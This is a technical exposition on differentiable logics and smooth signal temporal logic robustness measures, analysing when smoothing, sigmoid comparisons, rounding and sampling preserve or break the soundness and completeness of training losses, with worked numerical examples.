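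The drawback is that the loss is incomplete. With m = 0.5, the running example has zero loss only if one of the outputs is at most 2.5. At (2.8, 5), the formula is true, but ρ is 0.2 and the loss is 0.3.

| Loss | Zero when | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(−ρ, 0) | ρ ≥ 0 | not at ρ = 0 | yes |
| max(m − ρ, 0), with m > 0 | ρ ≥ m | yes | no, if satisfied signals can have ρ below m |

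A margin can also be too large to achieve. For the requirement that u lie between 2.5 and 3, the highest possible ρ is 0.25, at u = 2.75. With m = 0.5, the loss never falls below 0.25. For an equality a = b, ρ is −|a − b|, which is never positive, so no margin above 0 is achievable. One can instead require |a − b| to be at most some tolerance, which allows ρ to be positive.

One could also minimise −ρ directly, without a hinge. For a single signal, a negative loss then means that the signal satisfies the formula. But a negative average over several signals does not mean that all of them satisfy it. If one signal has ρ = 5 and another has ρ = −1, the average of −ρ is −2, although the second signal violates the formula. If the hinge is applied to each signal before averaging, the losses are 0 and 1, and their positive average of 0.5 shows that at least one signal violates the formula.

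### What "STL" means in differentiable logics

The minimum gives a learning algorithm little guidance. If two parts of an "and" both score −2, improving only one leaves the minimum at −2, so the algorithm gets no reward for the improvement. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem and designed a replacement for the minimum that avoids it. Later work on differentiable logics adopted their conjunction under the name "STL". The language that Affeldt and colleagues formalised in 2024, for example, has comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", but no "always", "eventually" or "until".

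Let the parts of the conjunction score a₁, …, a_M, let a_min be the lowest of these scores, and let ν be a positive constant. Write dᵢ for (aᵢ − a_min) / a_min, the amount by which part i exceeds the lowest score, relative to that score. The value of the conjunction is

- Σ a_min e^(dᵢ) e^(νdᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ) if a_min is below 0,
- Σ aᵢ e^(−νdᵢ) / Σ e^(−νdᵢ) if a_min is above 0,
- 0 if a_min is 0.

The sign of this conjunction always matches the sign of the minimum. If a_min is negative, every term in the numerator is a negative number multiplied by positive exponentials, and the denominator is positive, so the result is negative. If a_min is positive, the result is a weighted average of positive numbers, so it is positive. The proof of the sign theorem uses only the sign of the minimum, so it also works for this conjunction. Disjunction is computed by negating the parts, taking their conjunction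 and negating the result, so its sign matches the sign of the maximum. The running example again scores −2 at (5, 5).

The size of the value is less reliable than the sign. Suppose one part of a conjunction scores −2 and ν is 1. As the other part improves, the conjunction changes as follows:

| Score of the other part | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
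| Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction | −2 | −1.70 | −1.66 | −1.72 | −2.00 |

The conjunction's value rises with the early improvement, as intended, but then falls back towards −2. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any conjunction with all the properties they want must have some decline of this kind. Larger values of ν bring the result closer to the minimum. For example, with scores of −2 and 1, the result is −1.98 at ν = 3, the value they use in their experiments.

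When all parts are satisfied, the value of this conjunction can exceed the true margin. For example, with ν = 1, scores of 1 and 2 give 1.27, although a disturbance of 1.1 could make the weaker part false. The margin loss is still sound, but zero loss no longer guarantees that every part holds by at least m.

The formula has separate cases because a single smooth one could not have the right sign and also give two equally scored parts their shared score. If one part scores 0 and the other is positive, the conjunction must score 0, by continuity and the sign requirement. Its slope at (0, 0) is then zero along both axes, so a smooth function would hardly rise between (0, 0) and (0.01, 0.01). But a conjunction of two parts that both score 0.01 should score 0.01. Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore give up smoothness at points where several parts tie for the lowest score.

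They tested their conjunction on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two circular regions, visiting each at least once every four seconds, with a robustness of at least 0.05. They compared it with the minimum and with an arithmetic-geometric mean from earlier work. (Their printed formula for that mean gives scores of −1 and 1 the value 0.5, which has the wrong sign. It probably contains a maximum where it needs a minimum, which would give −0.5.) The three scales differ, but all three conjunctions are meant to have the same sign, so we can compare when each search first satisfies the task. In successful runs, the search using the new conjunction did so 20 to 25% sooner than the one using the minimum. However, the conjunctions' different slopes lead the search to different places, and without initial guidance towards a solution, the new conjunction led to a feasible one in only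 60% of 25 runs, compared with 84% for the minimum and 48% for the mean.

### The conflicting verdicts

The 2023 and 2024 papers reach opposite conclusions about STL with the Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction because they count different values as true.

Ślusarz and colleagues needed a single value for full truth and found none in the original paper, so they tried plus infinity, which no comparison reaches. Their "not sound" therefore means that soundness holds only vacuously, not that a false formula receives the value for truth. Completeness does fail under this reading, since 3 ≤ 5 is true but scores only 2. They considered scoring every true comparison as plus infinity and every false one as minus infinity, but this would lose the continuity that the logic was designed to have.

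Affeldt and colleagues instead divided the scale at 0, counted 0 as true and left out negation. Their computer-checked proof shows, for example, that if a conjunction scores at least 0, so does each of its parts. They also considered removing 0 from the scale, but this would complicate the comparisons and create a point where the function has no derivative.

Their theorem is stronger than its name suggests, because it covers scores below 0 as well as scores of at least 0. A formula that scores below 0 is false, so every true formula must score at least 0. For the language without negation, the result is therefore exact, meaning that a formula is true if and only if it scores at least 0.

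They also write that STL came without any soundness statement. Varnai and Dimarogonas do state one, that ρ is at least 0 if and only if the formula is satisfied, and argue that their conjunction meets it. They give the proof for a negative minimum and say that the positive case follows the same pattern.

The 2026 journal version uses a third convention, in which positive values are true, negative values are false and 0 is neither. Affeldt and colleagues don't prove soundness for this convention, but soundness follows from the sign theorem and holds even with negation.

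| Counts as true | Counts as false | Does "true" imply satisfied? | Does satisfied imply "true"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| plus infinity | minus infinity | yes, but no comparison qualifies | no, 3 ≤ 5 scores 2 |
| 0 and above | below 0 | only without negation | yes |
| above 0 | below 0 | yes | no, "3 = 3" scores 0 |

The journal version also distinguishes the Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction from its limit as ν grows, which is the ordinary minimum. For the limit, it adds an implication for which the sign theorem can fail. The score of "φ implies ψ" is plus infinity if φ scores no higher than ψ, and otherwise it is the score of ψ. The formula "(5 ≤ 4) implies (5 ≤ 3)" is true because its premise is false. But the premise scores −1 and the conclusion −2, so the formula scores −2, as if it were false. Its negation is false but scores 2, so even a margin loss with m = 1 would be zero. Writing the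 implication as "(not φ) or ψ" avoids the error, because the score is then the larger of 1 and −2, which is 1.

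## Which smoothings and numerical approximations break the guarantee?

The usual smooth substitute for the maximum can give a false "or" a positive score, so the loss can be zero while the formula is violated. The matching substitute for the minimum can give a true "and" a negative score, but it never gives a false "and" a positive one. Most repairs for "or" sacrifice completeness, meaning that a satisfied formula can have a positive loss, but some smooth functions always have the correct sign. If a comparison only approaches full truth, the loss never reaches zero, though rounding can turn a positive loss into exactly 0.

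### Log-sum-exp and its error

Signal temporal logic computes "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum. These functions are not differentiable where inputs tie for the minimum or maximum, and elsewhere the gradient is nonzero for only one input. If the system and the comparisons are linear, mixed-integer programming can handle both functions exactly. But this method needs an integer variable for every comparison at every time step, and its complexity is exponential in the number of these variables (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020, *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*). Researchers therefore replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations and use gradient-based optimization.

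The most common smoothing is log-sum-exp, which quantitative linear logic also uses. For scores a₁, …, aₙ and a positive constant β, it computes

- smooth maximum = (1/β) × ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₙ))
- smooth minimum = −(1/β) × ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₙ))

The slope for each part is its share of the sum, so every part has some slope and the slopes add up to 1.

Let M be the largest score. The sum in the smooth maximum contains e^(βM), and none of its n terms is larger, so the sum lies between e^(βM) and n × e^(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

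M ≤ smooth maximum ≤ M + ln(n)/β

The error is largest when all the scores are equal. The smooth minimum is the same function with the signs of its inputs and output changed, so if m is the smallest score,

m − ln(n)/β ≤ smooth minimum ≤ m

If the smooth minimum is positive, every part is positive, so "and" stays sound. It is no longer complete, because the smooth minimum can be negative even when every part is positive. With β = 0.25, two parts that each score 2 get a combined score of 2 − 2.77 = −0.77.

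For "or", the error has the opposite sign. In the running example, (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3), both comparisons score −2 at (u, v) = (5, 5). With β = 0.25, the smooth maximum is −2 + 2.77 = +0.77, so the false formula has a positive score and its hinge loss is 0. If training starts at (9, 9), it lowers both outputs equally and stops at about (5.77, 5.77), where the loss first reaches zero.

A larger β reduces the error, to 0.07 at β = 10, but concentrates the slope on the leading part. At (5, 5.5), the second comparison contributes 47% of the slope at β = 0.25 and less than 1% at β = 10.

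The error also grows with the number of parts, which for "eventually" is the number of measurements in the window. If x stays at 3.5, "eventually x ≤ 3" is false and every measurement scores −0.5. With β = 10, the smoothed score is −0.04 for 100 measurements but +0.03 for 200, so measuring the same signal twice as often makes the false formula appear satisfied.

This worst case, in which all scores tie, arises naturally with "until". *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a wheeled robot that must stay out of a red zone until it is in a green one. On one path, the robot cuts 0.015 m into the red zone, waits beside it and then stays in the green zone for the whole two-second window. The score for "until" is the best score among the 21 measured moments in that window, but the earlier violation gives all of them a score of −0.015. The smooth minimum lowers each of these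 scores by about 0.06 and the smooth maximum then adds 0.1, so a path that violates the specification scores +0.024. When Damera and colleagues minimised the robot's effort subject to a score of at least 0, the optimiser returned a path that went 0.058 m into the red zone.

Negation can make even the smooth minimum unsafe. The formula "not (3 < u and 3 < v)" means the same as the running example. At (5, 5), both strict comparisons score 2, their smooth minimum is −0.77, and changing the sign gives +0.77 again. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves every negation down to the comparisons before smoothing. Each of the next three repairs needs the same precaution.

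### Keeping the score below the true one

Gilpin and colleagues keep the smooth minimum for "and" but compute "or" as a weighted average in which higher scores have exponentially higher weights:

(a₁e^(βa₁) + … + aₙe^(βaₙ)) / (e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₙ))

An average never exceeds its largest term. By induction, a whole formula's smoothed score never exceeds its standard robustness, so a positive score implies that the formula holds. At (5, 5) the average is −2, which is the exact value.

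However, this smoothing is not complete, because a true formula can get a negative score. At (6, 2.5), the running example is true and its parts score −3 and 0.5, so its exact score is 0.5. With β = 0.25, the parts have weights 0.47 and 1.13, and their weighted average is −0.53. For two parts, the average is below the exact score by at most about 0.28/β, which is 1.11 here, so the smoothed score is guaranteed to be positive only when the exact score is above 1.11.

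The average's gradient can also point the wrong way. If u moves from 6 to 16, further from its limit, the score rises from −0.53 to +0.05 because the worse part loses nearly all its weight. At u = 16, a step that raises the score therefore increases u further. Soundness is unaffected because v still satisfies the formula, but the gradient would mislead an optimiser that could otherwise have fixed either part.

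Another repair subtracts the largest possible error, ln(n)/β, from the log-sum-exp maximum, which keeps all slopes positive. The running example then scores −2 at (5, 5) and −0.88 at (6, 2.5). The score now depends on how the formula is bracketed. A single "or" with three parts subtracts ln(3)/β, but nesting one two-part "or" inside another subtracts a total of ln(4)/β from the parts in the inner "or".

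Damera and colleagues propose a third substitute, based on an operation called sparsemax. For the maximum, it chooses non-negative weights pᵢ that add up to 1 and make

Σ pᵢaᵢ − (γ/2) × Σ pᵢ²

as large as possible, where γ is a positive constant. It then adds γ/(2n) to that largest value. The weighted sum is at most the largest score, and Σ pᵢ² is at least 1/n, so the result never exceeds the true maximum. It is also never more than γ/2 below it, however many parts there are. Parts that score far enough below the leader get a weight of exactly zero.

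These weights matter when a short violation is followed by a long wait. Damera and colleagues simulated a robot arm that overshoots into a zone reserved for a person and then waits outside it. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of log-sum-exp's slope on the violating moments fell from 22% to 4%, while sparsemax's share stayed at 100%. In 40-second tasks that started with a one-centimetre overshoot, the optimiser first found a path that satisfied the specification after a median of 17 updates with the corrected log-sum-exp and 1 with sparsemax.

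Both methods are conservative. A robot path that clears the red zone by 0.3 m scores 0.258 with the corrected log-sum-exp and 0.214 with sparsemax. When the required score was 0.2, both methods returned paths that cleared the zone by at least 0.2 m, while uncorrected log-sum-exp returned one that cleared it by only 0.146 m. The corrected log-sum-exp path took 1% more effort than the uncorrected one, and the sparsemax path took 4% more. However, a conservative score may reject every path when even the best one available has little clearance.

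A negative conservative score doesn't prove that the formula is false, as (6, 2.5) shows. *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems* (2024) uses a smooth maximum that never exceeds the true maximum, and wrongly concludes that a negative score implies a violation.

For that conclusion, one needs a score that never falls below the true one. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, obtain one by exchanging the two methods, so that "and" uses a weighted average and "or" uses log-sum-exp. They call this measure "reverse-sound" and recommend it for falsification, the search for inputs that violate a specification. (They use "complete" for a measure that is both sound and reverse-sound, which comes close to what "exact" means here.)

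### A safety threshold for nested formulas

One can also leave log-sum-exp unchanged and require a higher score. Welikala and colleagues give rules for adding up the errors in a nested formula. For each connective, they add its own largest error to the largest error among its parts.

With log-sum-exp, only "or", "eventually" and "until", which include a maximum, can make the score too high. The safety threshold is therefore the largest total of ln(n)/β over these operators on any path from the whole formula down to a comparison. If the smoothed score exceeds this threshold, the true robustness is positive. Similarly, "and" and "always" determine how far the score can be too low. β can differ between operators, provided that each operator's error is computed with its own β.

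If x is measured once a second, the requirement "always, from time 0 to 4, eventually within one second, x ≤ 3" applies "always" to five moments and "eventually" to two. The smoothed score can therefore be too high by up to ln(2)/β or too low by up to ln(5)/β. The signal 1, 2, 4, 2.5, 3.5, 1 satisfies the requirement with a robustness of 0.5.

| β | Smoothed score | Proves satisfaction if above | Proves violation if below | Verdict |
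|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.07 | −0.16 | satisfied |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.69 | −1.61 | undecided |

In the running example with β = 0.25, the threshold is 2.77, so the misleading score of 0.77 at (5, 5) no longer counts as success. For a threshold τ and a small margin m > 0, the loss max(τ + m − score, 0) is sound, but it is incomplete for the same reason as the conservative scores.

### Smooth functions with the right sign

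A smooth loss can still be exact. The squared hinge max(u − 3, 0)² has a continuous slope everywhere and is zero exactly when u ≤ 3. In *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) give exact tests that amount to the DL2 rules with squared hinges. They warn that such tests can be poorly conditioned, meaning that their values and slopes differ so much in size that optimisers struggle.

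Signed scores can be exact as well. In the 1960s, Vladimir Rvachev developed R-functions, whose sign depends only on the signs of their inputs, to describe geometric shapes by equations. His best-known pair is

- a and b: a + b − √(a² + b²)
- a or b: a + b + √(a² + b²)

The sign of the first always matches the sign of the minimum, because (a + b)² differs from a² + b² by 2ab.

- If both inputs are positive, 2ab is positive, so a + b exceeds the square root and the result is positive.
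- If one is negative and a + b is still positive, the other must be positive. Then 2ab is negative, so the square root is larger and the result is negative.
- If one is negative and a + b is zero or less, subtracting a positive square root gives a negative result.
- If the smaller input is 0, the result is b − b or a − a, which is 0.

The second function is the first with all signs changed, so its sign matches the maximum's. The running example scores −1.17 at (5, 5) and +0.54 at (6, 2.5), both with the correct sign. The sign theorem for signal temporal logic relies only on signs, so it still holds for formulas of any depth.

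Both functions have a slope everywhere except at a = b = 0. Multiplying them by a² + b² makes them smooth there too, but their slope at that point is then zero. Any smooth "and" with the right sign has zero slope there.

Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, build a smooth measure, D-GMSR, that handles any number of parts at once. In its simplest form, "and" for two parts is

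- (ε² + a²b²)^(1/4) − √ε if neither part is negative,
- √ε − √(ε + (a₋² + b₋²)/2) otherwise,

where a₋ is the smaller of a and 0, b₋ is the smaller of b and 0, and ε is a small positive constant. The first line is close to the geometric mean √(ab), and the second is close to minus the root mean square of the violations. "Or" again comes from changing all the signs. The running example scores −2.00 at (5, 5) and +0.35 at (6, 2.5) with ε = 10⁻⁸.

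Uzun and colleagues prove that the measure has a continuous slope and the same sign as the standard robustness for every formula. They state the theorem as "satisfied if and only if the score is at least 0". This fails at exactly 0 when the language includes negation, as it also does under the standard rules. The constant ε makes the measure smooth but flattens it in a thin strip next to the boundary. When one of two parts joined by "and" is violated, the slope is about 0.7 at first, but falls to zero over roughly the last ten-thousandth before the boundary.

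One of their tests shows why the slope matters even when the sign is right. A vehicle has to travel from (0, 0) to (8, 0) through nine points, each at most 1.5 from the previous one, and at least one point must lie inside a circle. On the initial path, the second point is closest to the circle but cannot reach it in a single step. With β = 25, the slope of the measure from Gilpin and colleagues acted almost exclusively on that point, and the path never satisfied the requirement. The slope of D-GMSR acted on all the points, most strongly on the closest, until a different one entered the circle.

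R-functions and D-GMSR preserve the sign of the margin but not its size, so a positive score is enough to show that the formula holds but not how much disturbance it can withstand. If the two parts of an "and" score 1 and 9, for example, D-GMSR gives the whole a score of about 3, although a disturbance of 1.1 could make the first part false. Damera and colleagues found the same weakness in a related mean-based measure, which gave one path a score of 1.69 when its clearance was 0.3 m. When they required a score of 0.2, paths optimised with that measure had real clearances of 0.141 m with one choice of settings and less than 0.001 m with another.

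Uzun and Açıkmeşe extend D-GMSR to continuous time. They evaluate the formula at every intermediate point that the vehicle simulation already computes, instead of only at the few points where the optimiser chooses a control. Their guarantee holds up to the accuracy of the simulation's numerical integration.

A 2025 method by Han and colleagues, described by Damera and colleagues, removes the smoothing error. It replaces "the minimum is at least 0" with one constraint per part. For "the maximum is at least 0", it requires some weighted average of the parts to be at least 0, and the optimiser chooses the weights. This condition is exact because no weighted average exceeds the maximum, and putting all the weight on the largest part gives the maximum itself. At (6, 2.5), for example, putting all the weight on the second comparison gives 0.5. The method adds variables and constraints in proportion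 to the size of the formula, so it suits planning a single path better than training a network on many inputs.

### Comparisons that never reach full truth

In fuzzy logics, smoothing can enter through the comparisons. A common choice is the sigmoid function, which turns the margin 3 − u into the truth value

1 / (1 + e^(−k(3 − u)))

for some positive constant k. This value is 0.5 at u = 3 and approaches 1 as u falls, but never reaches it. In Gödel and product logic, "and" and "or" have the value 1 only if some comparison does, so every formula built from such comparisons stays below 1. The loss 1 − t, where t is the formula's truth value, is then never zero. It is sound only because there is no case to test, and training keeps pushing u down long after the specification holds. Rescaling the hyperbolic tangent to the range from 0 to 1 gives the same curve.

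The smooth version of the hinge, ln(1 + e^(u − 3)), has the same defect. It is positive for every u.

Sigmoid comparisons work better with a threshold of 0.5. The sigmoid is increasing, so applying it before or after a minimum or maximum gives the same result. With 1 − x as negation, Gödel logic on sigmoid comparisons therefore gives the standard robustness value, mapped by the sigmoid into the range from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 means that the robustness is positive. Product logic doesn't have this property, because its "or" can exceed 0.5 when both parts are below 0.5.

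On a computer, rounding makes the sigmoid reach exactly 1. In single precision, the 32-bit number format common in machine learning, this happens once k(3 − u) exceeds about 17. With k = 10, the comparison is therefore fully true only when u is below about 1.3. This creates an accidental safety margin of about 1.7, which changes with the number format.

A small constant inside the connectives can have a similar effect. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe a system that trains networks on fuzzy formulas, mainly with product logic. The product xy has no slope when both truth values are 0, and x + y − xy has none when both are 1. To keep some slope in these cases, their stabilised operators first shift the inputs slightly, using a small constant ε:

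- "And" multiplies (1 − ε)x + ε by (1 − ε)y + ε.
- "Or" applies the usual product-logic rule to (1 − ε)x and (1 − ε)y.

The stabilised "and" still equals 1 exactly when both inputs do, but the stabilised "or" can no longer reach 1. Its value is 1 − ε if one input is fully true and the other fully false, and 1 − ε² if both are fully true. With ε = 0.0001, the loss for a formula that holds can therefore stay at 0.0001. This is harmless for training, but a program that stops only when the loss is exactly zero would run forever.

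### Rounding to zero

Proofs about these losses normally assume real numbers, and Damera and colleagues explicitly limit their guarantee to exact arithmetic. Rounding doesn't break the DL2 rule for "and", because a sum of non-negative numbers rounds to 0 only if all of them are 0. It can break the product rule for "or", because the product of two small positive numbers can round to 0.

Underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to 0, can make the loss unsound. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so if two comparisons each fail by 10⁻²³, the product of the two violations is 10⁻⁴⁶ and underflows to exactly 0. Violations this small can occur only when the limit is at or very near 0, for example when a probability that should be 0 is 10⁻²³. They cannot occur for u ≤ 3, because the next single-precision number after 3 is larger by 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

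Long formulas are a more serious problem. Suppose at least one of 100 outputs must be at most 3, and all of them are 3.3. The DL2 loss is 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵³, which rounds to 0 in single precision even though every output is clearly above 3. The slope for each output is the product of the other 99 violations, so it also rounds to 0, and training stops. An "eventually" over 100 moments, translated as one long "or", has the same problem. In double precision, the loss rounds to 0 with about 620 such outputs. In half precision, where the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, eight outputs of 3.1 are enough.

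Taking the smallest violation instead of the product gives 0.3 for the 100 outputs, which avoids underflow here. However, the gradient is then nonzero only for the output with the smallest violation.

Rounding near 1 can also make product fuzzy logic unsound. Suppose at least one of forty outputs must be at most 3, and all of them are 12. With the scaled comparison of Affeldt and colleagues, each comparison has the value 1 − 9/15 = 0.4, so "or" has the value 1 − 0.6⁴⁰, about 10⁻⁹ below 1. The largest single-precision number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away from it, so the result rounds to 1 and the loss is zero. Computing the difference from 1 directly, as 0.6⁴⁰, keeps the loss positive.

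Underflow can also make a true formula look false. D-GMSR computes "always" from the product of the squared scores. If x ≤ 3 holds by 0.5 at each of 600 moments, this product is 0.25⁶⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁶¹, which is too small even for double precision. A program that evaluates the published formula literally with ε = 10⁻⁸ gets 0 for the first term and −0.0001 for the whole score. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying the scores prevents this.

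### The direction each approximation preserves

For signed scores, this table counts a positive score as true and leaves aside a true robustness of exactly 0.

| Approximation | Preserves | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp for "and" | soundness | completeness |
| Log-sum-exp for "or" | completeness | soundness |
| Weighted average, corrected log-sum-exp or sparsemax for "or" | soundness | completeness |
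| Log-sum-exp throughout, with a safety threshold | soundness | completeness |
| Sums and products of squared violations | both | the slope at the boundary |
| R-functions and D-GMSR | both | the size of the margin |
| Weights chosen by the optimiser | both | neither, but adds variables |
| Sigmoid comparisons in Gödel or product logic, with full truth as the target | soundness | completeness |
| Stabilised "or" in Logic Tensor Networks | soundness | completeness |
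| DL2 "or" with underflow | completeness | soundness |
| Product-logic "or" rounded to 1 | completeness | soundness |
| D-GMSR "always" with underflow | soundness | completeness |

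## Does zero loss on sampled inputs show that the property holds for all inputs?

Zero loss on a finite set of inputs shows that the property holds at those inputs, but the network may violate it at others. Testing on fresh random samples can show that violations are rare, but cannot rule them out. A search for counterexamples can prove that a violation exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds. For zero loss to prove the property for every input in a region, the loss must be at least as large as the worst-case loss there. Some training methods compute such a loss, but it is often positive even when the property holds.

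### Four different losses

Let ℓ(x) be the loss of a formula at input x, for a network with fixed weights. Assume that ℓ is never negative and is zero exactly where the formula holds, as in DL2. People use the word "loss" for four different quantities:

| Quantity | Definition | If it is zero, the formula holds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at one input | ℓ(x) | at x |
| Sample average | mean of ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(xₙ) | at each of the n samples |
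| Expected loss | mean of ℓ(x) over a probability distribution | everywhere except on a set of probability zero |
| Worst-case loss | largest ℓ(x) in a region | at every input in the region |

The sample average is zero only if every term is, because no term is negative. The worst-case loss is zero only if ℓ is zero throughout the region, because no value exceeds the largest one. (If there is no largest value, the least upper bound takes its place and the argument still works.)

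If the expected loss is zero, the inputs that violate the formula have probability zero, so the formula holds "almost everywhere". To prove this, suppose ℓ is at least 0.1 with probability q. The expected loss is then at least 0.1 × q, so q must be zero. The same argument works for 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Every violating input has a loss above one of these thresholds, and a sequence of sets with probability zero still has probability zero when combined.

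If ℓ is also continuous, the formula holds at every input in the distribution's support. An input is in the support if every ball around it has positive probability. If ℓ were 0.2 at such an input, then by continuity it would be above 0.1 throughout some ball around that input. That ball has positive probability, so the expected loss would be positive.

A strict inequality can make the loss discontinuous, and then the expected loss can be zero even though the property fails at some input. Suppose the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, the network outputs 3 − |x − 0.5|, and the property requires the output to be below 3. The property fails only at x = 0.5, where the DL2 loss jumps from 0 to ξ. Since x equals 0.5 with probability zero, the expected loss is zero.

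Inputs outside the support are a bigger practical concern. Adversarial robustness is a requirement on slightly altered images, and the process that generates handwritten digits may never produce those alterations. In that case, zero expected loss over the digits doesn't show whether the requirement holds for the altered images. Flinkow and colleagues therefore use a training objective that takes the worst-case loss in a small cube around each data point, then the expected value over data points. If the loss is non-negative and exact, and the logical part of this objective is zero, the formula holds throughout the cube around almost every data point. In practice, training replaces the distribution with a finite dataset and the worst case with the result of a PGD search, and either replacement can hide a violation.

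### How easily samples miss a violation

Most networks contain the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Three of these are enough to build a narrow spike. For an input x between 0 and 1, take the network

f(x) = 2 + 40,000 × (ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.500075) + ReLU(x − 0.50015))

Suppose a function f outputs 2 almost everywhere but rises to 5 just above x = 0.5. The requirement f(x) ≤ 3 fails on an interval of length 0.0001, which is one ten-thousandth of the input range. The probability that 1,000 uniform samples all miss this interval is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. It takes about 30,000 samples to hit the interval at least once with probability 0.95.

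Violations can be much harder to find by random sampling when each input has many dimensions. A digit image in MNIST has 784 pixels. If the violating inputs fill a cube whose sides are half as long as those of the allowed cube, they make up only 1 part in 2⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 1 in 10²³⁶. No feasible number of uniform samples would be likely to include one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying neural controllers, accordingly advises against building the training set by simple random sampling when the specification must hold on the whole domain.

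Samples can prove the property if we also know a limit on how steep the network can be. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, the slope of the network f never exceeds 10 in size, and we test a grid with a spacing of 0.01. Every x is within 0.005 of a grid point, so f(x) exceeds the value there by at most 0.05. If f is at most 2.95 at every grid point, then f(x) ≤ 3 for every x in the range. This proof doesn't apply to the spike, because its slope of 40,000 exceeds the limit. The method is impractical for 784-pixel images, because a grid with only two values per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ points.

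Some logics build the sample into the meaning of "for all". In the system of Badreddine and colleagues, a variable stands for a finite list of examples. If the formula has truth values a₁, …, aₙ on this list, "for all" has the value

1 − (((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where p is at least 1. This equals 1 exactly when every listed example has the value 1, so it is exact for the list if the formula inside is exact, but it doesn't cover any other input. It also dilutes isolated failures. With p = 2, a single value of 0.75 among 1,000 examples lowers the result only to 0.992. (As with "or", the numerically stabilised version cannot reach 1.)

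Their language can also restrict "for all" to examples that meet a condition. If no example meets it, the formula's value is 1 (fully true) by convention. Suppose the requirement is that f(x) ≤ 3 whenever x is above 0.9. With ten samples drawn uniformly from [0, 1], there is a 35% chance that none is above 0.9. The formula's value is then 1, although nobody has tested the network on any input above 0.9.

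Ślusarz and colleagues object to finite lists because a loss should account for the unknown distribution the data come from. *NeSyCat* (2026) meets this objection by replacing the sum with an integral over a probability distribution. Full truth then means that the formula holds almost everywhere, instead of only on a list. But a program that estimates the integral from samples can still report full truth when a violation lies between the samples.

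### What a clean fresh sample proves

Random samples do support a weaker claim, that violations are rare. Let p now be the violation rate, the probability that a random input violates the formula. The chance that n independent samples all satisfy it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is at least ln(1/δ)/n, this chance is at most δ. So after n samples without a violation, we can state that

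p < ln(1/δ)/n

and this procedure leads to a false statement with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.3% after 1,000 clean samples and 0.01% after 30,000. It applies to any network and any number of inputs, but it never reaches zero. The spike network is no exception, since its violation rate of 0.01% is well below the 0.3% that 1,000 clean samples allow us to claim.

The calculation requires the network to be fixed before the samples are drawn. Training samples don't meet this condition, because training adjusts the weights to make the loss small on exactly those inputs. For example, a network could output 5 everywhere except in 1,000 extremely narrow dips, one at each training input, where its output falls to 2. This network satisfies f(x) ≤ 3 at all 1,000 training inputs and violates it almost everywhere else. Applying the formula to the training samples would give a violation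 rate below 0.3%, when the true rate is close to 100%.

The bound can be extended to cover every network that training might have produced. If there are H possible networks, the chance that at least one with a violation rate of r or more passes all n tests is at most H × e^(−rn). Setting this equal to δ gives a bound of ln(H/δ)/n on the violation rate of any network that passes. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With 60,000 training inputs, the bound is about 370, which is useless because no rate exceeds 1. Sharper theories of generalisation exist, but zero training loss alone is not enough for a useful bound.

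Reusing test samples causes a milder version of the same problem. If we choose the best of 300 fixed networks with the same 1,000 samples, the bound for δ = 0.05 rises from 0.3% to 0.87%. If earlier test results influence which networks we try next, even this correction is too small.

Researchers who study provably robust image classifiers commonly tune training settings on the test set. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) did the same for their main comparison, with 300 trials per method and benchmark, then repeated part of it with a separate validation set. Tuning on the test set always gave better combinations of ordinary and provably robust accuracy for the smaller of two allowed pixel changes, and almost always did for the larger. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated performance.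 Part of the gap may arise because the validation set took 20% of the training images, presumably leaving fewer to train on.

### Searching for counterexamples

In DL2, Fischer and colleagues search for inputs that violate the property instead of choosing inputs at random. For each training input, an adversary runs PGD over the allowed inputs z to lower L(¬φ), and the optimiser then takes one gradient step on the weights to lower L(φ) at the resulting z.

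For example, suppose the network is f(z) = w × z with weight w = 4, and the property is that f(z) ≤ 3 for every z from 0 to 1. At the starting point z = 0.5, the output is 2, so the negation, 3 < f(z), has a loss of 1, and the slope of that loss with respect to z is −4. A PGD step of size 0.1 moves z to 0.9, where the output is 3.6, which is a counterexample. There, L(φ) is 0.6 and its slope with respect to w is 0.9, so a weight step of size 0.5 lowers w to 3.55. Repeating this brings w down towards 3, where the property holds for every allowed z.

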